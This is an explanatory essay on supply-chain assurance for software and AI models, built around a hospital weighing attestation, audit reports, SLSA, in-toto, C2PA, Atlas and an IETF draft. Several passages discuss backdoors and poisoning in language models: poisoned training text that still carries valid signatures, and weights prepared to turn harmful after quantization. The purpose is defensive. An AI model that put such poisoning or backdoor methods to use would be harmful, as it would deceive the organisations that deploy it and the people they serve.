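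The hospital no longer has to trust the provider about which program is running, but it has to trust Intel or AMD, NVIDIA, and whoever supplies the expected measurements. In 2025 researchers extracted keys that sign quotes by attaching inexpensive devices to servers' memory. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to withstand such physical attacks. A hosting company has physical access to its servers, so the hospital still has to trust the company's staff not to tamper with them.

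Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for trusted hardware, but they are far too slow for this purpose. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image model with 68 million weights.

### Audit reports

Attestation is also available only if the provider chooses to offer it. Buyers of hosted software mostly rely instead on SOC 2 reports and similar audits, which don't verify the same things as attestation.

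| Question | Remote attestation | Audit report |
|---|---|---|
| Which software is running now? | Yes, identified by its hash | No, the report covers a past date or period |
| Which weights are in use? | Yes, if the program measures them | Usually not |
| Which employees can see customers' data? | Only for data inside the protected machine | Yes, if the auditor tested access controls |
| Does the vendor keep backups and report intrusions? | No | Yes, if these are within the audit's scope |

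For the scheduling program, the last two questions may matter more to the hospital than the first. Patients' names end up in databases, backups and exported files, most of which are outside any protected machine. A hosted program may consist of dozens of services that the vendor updates every day, and each update changes a measurement. Unless somebody reviewed every new version and published its expected measurement, the officer would be comparing hashes that nobody could explain.

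Attestation suits the hosted Qwen model better, because the model has a fixed set of weights and one main program. It could even lead the hospital to reconsider whether to send referral letters to a provider, since the processor and the graphics card would protect the text while the model processes it. An auditor could report that staff had followed a policy against reading customers' text, but couldn't rule out that somebody had read it.

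## Can one framework cover all three?

The hospital has different kinds of evidence for each type of software it runs. The scheduling program came with a certificate and an auditor's report, the open-source libraries came with build records from GitHub, and the quantized Qwen model came with a description written by its uploader. The security officer would rather keep all this evidence in one format and use one program to determine what the hospital may install.

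People arguing about a single framework often mean different things by it. Advocates mostly want a shared way to write, sign and check claims, while critics mostly doubt that this would give buyers as much assurance about a model as they can get about a library.

### The argument for one framework

The advocates' argument has four premises:

1. Anyone can identify any artefact by its hash.
2. One format for signed statements can hold any claim about the artefact with that hash.
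3. The same login identities and public logs can vouch for the signers of programs, libraries and models.
4. One policy can compare the statements with a buyer's requirements and admit or refuse the artefact.
5. Therefore one framework can cover all three kinds of artefact.

Chaudhuri and colleagues at Google make the fullest case for a single framework. They treat models as programs, similar to the intermediate code that an interpreter runs, and training as a build. They conclude that companies can extend the protections they already use for code to models, rather than invent new ones.

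The premise about hashes holds for any finished file. CoSAI points out that a signing program can combine the hashes of a model's files into one root hash, which other documents, such as an SLSA record, can use to refer to the whole model. It doesn't hold for everything that goes into a model. Google's white paper makes an exception for data that keeps changing, such as anonymized search logs, because there is no final version to hash. The premise also doesn't cover where the expected hash comes from. *Caleta* (2026) describes a tool for running language models locally that checks files against an unsigned list of hashes.

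The in-toto format supports the premise about claims. *Kettle* lists code reviews and vulnerability scans among the claims that already use it, and one artefact can collect many such statements over its life. CoSAI sorts the claims a buyer might need about a model into three kinds: its hash, the process and inputs that produced it, and its properties, such as a test score.

The format can also take claims that its designers never planned for. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) describes a design that uses it to record which sessions of an AI coding agent led to a change in a program, along with the model, the tools and the human reviewer. The design needs only a new predicate type, but the paper doesn't report running it. Kainan and Hershman also point out that a signature doesn't make a statement true or stop anyone from deleting it.

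CoSAI addresses false statements with the claimant model, in which every claim ends with "as attested by identity A". The buyer decides whether to believe A, then checks the signature, and trusts A less if the claim turns out to be false. This works for a vendor that wants to keep its customers, but it works badly for an anonymous uploader who can open a new account, and for claims about training data, because hardly anyone would find out if they were false.

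OpenSSF has done the most to put shared identities into practice. It hosts both SLSA and Sigstore, and its OMS format for signing models wraps an in-toto statement in Sigstore's file format. OMS also accepts ordinary certificates, so a publisher that already signs its software can sign its models with the same kind of key. NVIDIA, which helped define OMS, reports that adding it to its publishing process was easy.

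The best evidence for the premise about policy comes from Google, where a system called Binary Authorization for Borg controls which programs may run on production computers. It requires that several people have approved the code, that an approved build system produced the program, and that a tamper-evident record identifies the source. Google created it to stop a single insider from changing live software, introduced it gradually, and in 2021 published a version for other organisations as SLSA.

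Google can enforce such a policy because it writes the code, runs the build system and controls the computers that run the programs. The hospital controls only its own computers. Google's white paper addresses this difference and recommends treating the publisher of an outside model as untrusted.

These premises support the conclusion that one framework can store, sign and compare claims about all three kinds of artefact. They don't show that a claim about a model is as well supported as the same claim about a library.

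### Where models differ from software

Several sources say that methods built for software are not enough for AI. CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) says that traditional security measures alone cannot deal with the risks of AI, although CoSAI also recommends signing models with formats built for software. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) attributes the problem to non-determinism, "behavioral coupling" and "multi-parent lineage". The hospital's letter-summary program is an example of behavioral coupling because it depends on how Qwen phrases its answers, so a new version of the model can break the program even if its code stays the same.

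The most serious objection to a single framework is that nobody can check a large training run by repeating it, so a buyer has to trust whoever signed the training record. An advocate can reply that software users rarely rebuild anything either. None of SLSA's build levels requires a reproducible build, and most users of an npm package with a build record trust GitHub.

This reply is right about current practice but doesn't address who signs the record, and a company that trains a large model usually vouches for its own cluster. Chaudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that the higher SLSA levels are particularly hard to reach for models. At those levels, the part of the system that writes the record has to be outside the control of whoever starts the run, so somebody would have to build shared training services with graphics cards or similar chips. Engineers can also add data or code to a training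 run that has already started, so the record can miss more.

Google is exploring the cheaper method of reconstructing the record from the logs of its storage systems. Those logs include every file a run opened, even those the engineers forgot to declare. However, low-level logs are hard to match to particular models and datasets, and an outside buyer would still be relying on Google's account of its own computers.

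The objection about lineage is that a model can have several parents, as when a developer merges three fine-tuned models. The formats can record this, since an SLSA record can list any number of inputs and SPDX can connect a model to several others. Getting people to fill in the fields is harder. If a developer leaves a needed library off a package's dependency list, users soon report it because the package fails when they install it. A merged or fine-tuned model runs even if nobody has named its parents. An adapter is the exception, because it doesn't work without its base model.

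Vulnerability records are also less useful when a model's parent isn't recorded. Researchers publish security advisories about models, but *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that nothing reliably connects a vulnerable model to its derivatives and the applications that use it. The study had to combine several unconnected data sources to trace the spread of vulnerable models, which it found were still widely used in established open-source projects.

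Advocates can reply that this is a reason to record every model's parents, but such records would not make repairs quicker. Library developers can often release a corrected version within hours, while correcting a model may take another long and expensive training run, and then each derivative needs correcting too.

The last objection is that an artefact's origin doesn't determine its behaviour. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) applies this to SLSA records, in-toto statements and model inventories, and warns against automatically treating any of them as proof that a system is safe. The XZ Utils backdoor showed that the objection holds for software too. But a buyer can at least read a library's source code, and has less other evidence to rely on when a model's origin reveals little.

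The framework can at least include test results. Google is considering running evaluations in trusted execution environments and publishing the scores as in-toto statements, so that buyers don't have to take an evaluator's word for them. Such a statement would show that a model with a given hash got a given score. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed claims about training and releases, but says that subtle backdoors may need separate, specialized tests. It also says that combining software's guarantees with AI provenance in one framework remains an open challenge.

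### What the proposals tie together

Five proposals could each serve as all or part of the common framework. They cover different amounts of the path from training data to the summary of a patient's letter.

SLSA with in-toto ties an output's hash to a builder and to the inputs that the builder recorded. CycloneDX and SPDX tie a product to a list of its parts. Chaudhuri and colleagues question whether models need both kinds of record. They think an SLSA record can hold the same supply-chain information as a model's bill of materials and that the rest belongs in a model card, though they say they may change their minds. This is reasonable for a company that trains its own models, but the hospital can't write an honest build record for a model that somebody else built without its seeing the process, although it can still write a bill of materials. Kainan and Hershman also observe that a bill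 of materials lists what an artefact contains but leaves out the process that produced it.

C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, began with photographs and news media, where its signed records show who made an image and how others edited it. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies the same records to models. Each dataset or earlier model used to make a new model becomes an "ingredient" with its own hash, so a fine-tuned model has two ingredients, the base model and the new data. Developers can also record each training checkpoint with the previous checkpoint and the data used since then, which lets them trace two later versions back to the point where they split. Weight and dataset files usually have no room for these records, so the records go in a separate file.

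Under C2PA, an adapter used with a base model can count as a fine-tuned model, with the base model among its ingredients, or the two can count as an ensemble of separate models that work together. C2PA doesn't yet explain how to record ensembles. Two honest suppliers could therefore describe the same combination differently, and a policy that looked for the base model where one supplier records it would miss it in the other's record.

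The guidance also overstates the benefit when it says that a model trained with protected data and software can "make secure predictions". If an attacker planted text in a dataset before its makers signed it, the signature would only protect the poisoned dataset from later changes.

Atlas is a research framework from Intel's laboratories that tries to connect every stage of a model's life. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, describe how it records one stage, such as fine-tuning:

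1. A program running beside the training job hashes every input and asks a verification service whether the hash and its earlier records are acceptable.
2. The job runs in a trusted execution environment, which measures the software.
3. When the job ends, the program lists the inputs, the outputs and the measurements, adds the hashes of the inputs' own records, and signs the result with a key created inside the environment.
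4. It sends the signed record to a transparency log built on Sigstore's.

A verifier can start from the finished model and follow these hashes back as far as its policy requires. *Kettle* uses a similar method for ordinary software, placing the hash of an in-toto statement in a hardware-signed report. The same kind of evidence can therefore cover a compiled program and a fine-tuned model, which is one argument for a single framework.

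Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas on fine-tuning two fairly small models, the language model BERT and a model that ranks search results. It added less than 8% to the training time, mostly for producing the records. The researchers call this figure preliminary, so it isn't a reliable basis for planning a large run. Large models train on many graphics cards, and Atlas protected the data on its way to a card but didn't fully cover the card itself. The prototype also put the verification service in the same component that collected the evidence, so the test didn't show how well an independent verifier would work.

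Atlas allows for a dishonest model producer, which SLSA records from a company's own cluster cannot protect against. If a producer secretly fine-tuned a model outside Atlas, a verifier would notice that the new weights had no record. But if the producer put poisoned text in the declared dataset, the record would still be genuine, so verifying it would not expose the poisoning. Atlas also assumes that nobody physically attacks the hardware, which is a large assumption when a company trains a model on computers in its own building.

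Intel sells the processors that Atlas's prototype relies on. It has also released *Atlas CLI*, a command-line tool from the project, as open-source software. According to the documentation for version 0.3.0, the code is not stable and not intended for production.

Sharif's draft for the IETF covers the widest range, from the training data to each answer. It has a signed record for the data, the weights, the quantized copy and the running deployment, and each record contains the hash of the one before. The deployment's key then signs every answer. An auditor could in principle start with a single answer, such as a summary of a letter, and work back to the root hash of the training documents.

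The draft's record for quantization lists the rounding errors in each layer, and the draft advises verifiers to reject a model if these errors are unusually large. This check could reveal a careless substitution, but it would probably miss an attack in which somebody prepares the original weights to misbehave after honest quantization. Rounding to the nearest multiple of a step s moves no weight by more than s/2, whether or not the original weights were harmless. The draft cites an 88.7% success rate for planting harmful behaviour in quantized models that pass the standard checks.

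The draft's introduction mentions fine-tuning, but the chain has no separate record for fine-tuning or merging. The provider holds the root key, and anyone with that key can forge the whole chain. The draft therefore protects customers against outsiders much better than against a dishonest provider.

| Proposal | What it ties together | Main omissions | Status and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLSA with in-toto | An output, its builder and the recorded inputs | Unrecorded inputs, behaviour | Version 1.2; build records for 2.0% to 6.6% of packages on four registries; early use for fine-tuning |
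| CycloneDX and SPDX | A product and its declared parts | How somebody made it, whether the list is true | Established for software, with fields for models since 2023 and 2024; SPDX is an ISO standard |
| C2PA's guidance | A model and its signed ingredients | Ensembles, proof that training used the ingredients | Established in photography and journalism; weak tools for models in 2025 |
| Atlas | Each stage, the hardware's report and the stage before | Graphics cards in the prototype, physical attacks | Research prototype; tool not ready for production |
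| Sharif's draft | Each answer, the deployed weights and the training data | Fine-tuning, merging, tests of behaviour | One person's proposal; first revision expired on 2 October 2026 |

CoSAI considered SPDX and C2PA as formats for model signatures but preferred in-toto because the others do more than a signature needs. Organisations could still combine in-toto with a bill of materials, because an in-toto statement can refer to one by its hash. CoSAI expects progress in three steps: signatures on single models, then signatures that connect a model to its parents, then detailed records that a policy can evaluate. NVIDIA's signed catalogue is at the first step. Suppliers will be at different steps for years, so a policy has to handle missing records.

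### One policy for three artefacts

Suppose the officer writes seven rules and applies them to three artefacts, each on the day somebody asks to install it:

- The scheduling program. The vendor has signed the installer, keeps the source code private and supplies an SBOM under its contract. The release is two weeks old.
- The npm library @tanstack/history, version 1.161.9, ten minutes after its upload. This is the real release that contained malware from a poisoned build cache.
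- A four-bit copy of Qwen3.8-27B from an uploader unconnected to Alibaba. The uploader names Qwen as the parent but has signed nothing and kept no record of the conversion. The file is a month old.

The details of the program and the model are assumptions. Each cell gives the result, followed by the trust root on which it depends.

| Rule | Vendor program | npm library | Quantized model |
|---|---|---|---|
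| The expected publisher signed the file's hash | Met; the certificate authority | Met; GitHub and Sigstore | Not met; Hugging Face |
| A signed build record names the expected source and a trusted builder | Cannot be checked; the vendor | Met; GitHub | Not met; the uploader |
| An independent rebuild gave the same bytes | Cannot be checked; the vendor | Not met; whoever does the rebuild | Cannot be checked; the uploader |
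| The supplier lists components, parent models and training data, where these exist | Met; the vendor | Met; TanStack | Not met; Alibaba and the uploader |
| No public database lists a flaw | Met; the database and the vendor's SBOM | Met; the database | Cannot be checked; Alibaba |
| The release is at least three days old | Met; the timestamping service | Not met; npm | Met; Hugging Face |
| The artefact has no hidden harmful behaviour | Cannot be checked; the vendor | Cannot be checked; TanStack | Cannot be checked; Alibaba and the uploader |

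"Cannot be checked" means that the hospital lacks the information to decide. For example, it can't repeat the uploader's conversion because GGUF files don't record the compiler and processor that produced them. The officer can check the model against the hash on Hugging Face, but that hash comes from the same site as the file, so the model fails the rule on signatures.

If the officer required every rule to be met, the hospital could install none of the three. If the officer refused artefacts only for rules marked "not met", the hospital would install the vendor's program and refuse the library and the model. This second policy rewards secrecy. The vendor avoids refusal on two rules because nobody outside can see its source code or its builds, while a supplier that opened its build to inspection could fail.

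Kainan and Hershman would close this loophole by refusing anything with a missing or unverifiable record. That suits a company checking its own programmers' work, the case they have in mind, but the hospital would have to give up most commercial software. CoSAI prefers a fallback that keeps whatever checks are still possible. For the scheduling program, the officer could accept a recent audit of the vendor's build servers instead of a readable build record, and write down that the auditor is now a trust root.

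Only the rule on rebuilding and the three-day wait stop the malicious library. The rule on rebuilding would also stop most harmless npm packages, since few have an independent rebuild, so the hospital would probably drop that rule. Only the wait would then stop the library, and by the time it ended, the rule on known flaws would stop the library too.

The same wait does almost nothing for the model, because hardly anyone examines the weights of newly uploaded models for backdoors. The rule is marked "met" in both columns if the release is old enough, but only software benefits much from the wait.

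If the hospital converts Alibaba's original weights itself, its own computer and the conversion program replace the uploader in the table. The hospital can then meet the rules on build records and rebuilding by itself, and it meets the rule on signatures if Alibaba has signed the originals. The training data is still undisclosed, no database covers the weights, and hidden behaviour still can't be ruled out.

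One program could apply all seven rules. Open Policy Agent, for instance, is a policy engine that takes structured data and returns a decision. It can only evaluate the fields it receives, so somebody still has to decide what evidence is sufficient in each column. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* recommends using each record only for the properties that a trusted profile allows it to establish. The hospital therefore needs three profiles. The vendor profile allows an audit to replace a build record, the library profile requires a waiting period to protect against new malware, and the model profile accepts only weights from the original maker, which the hospital converts itself.
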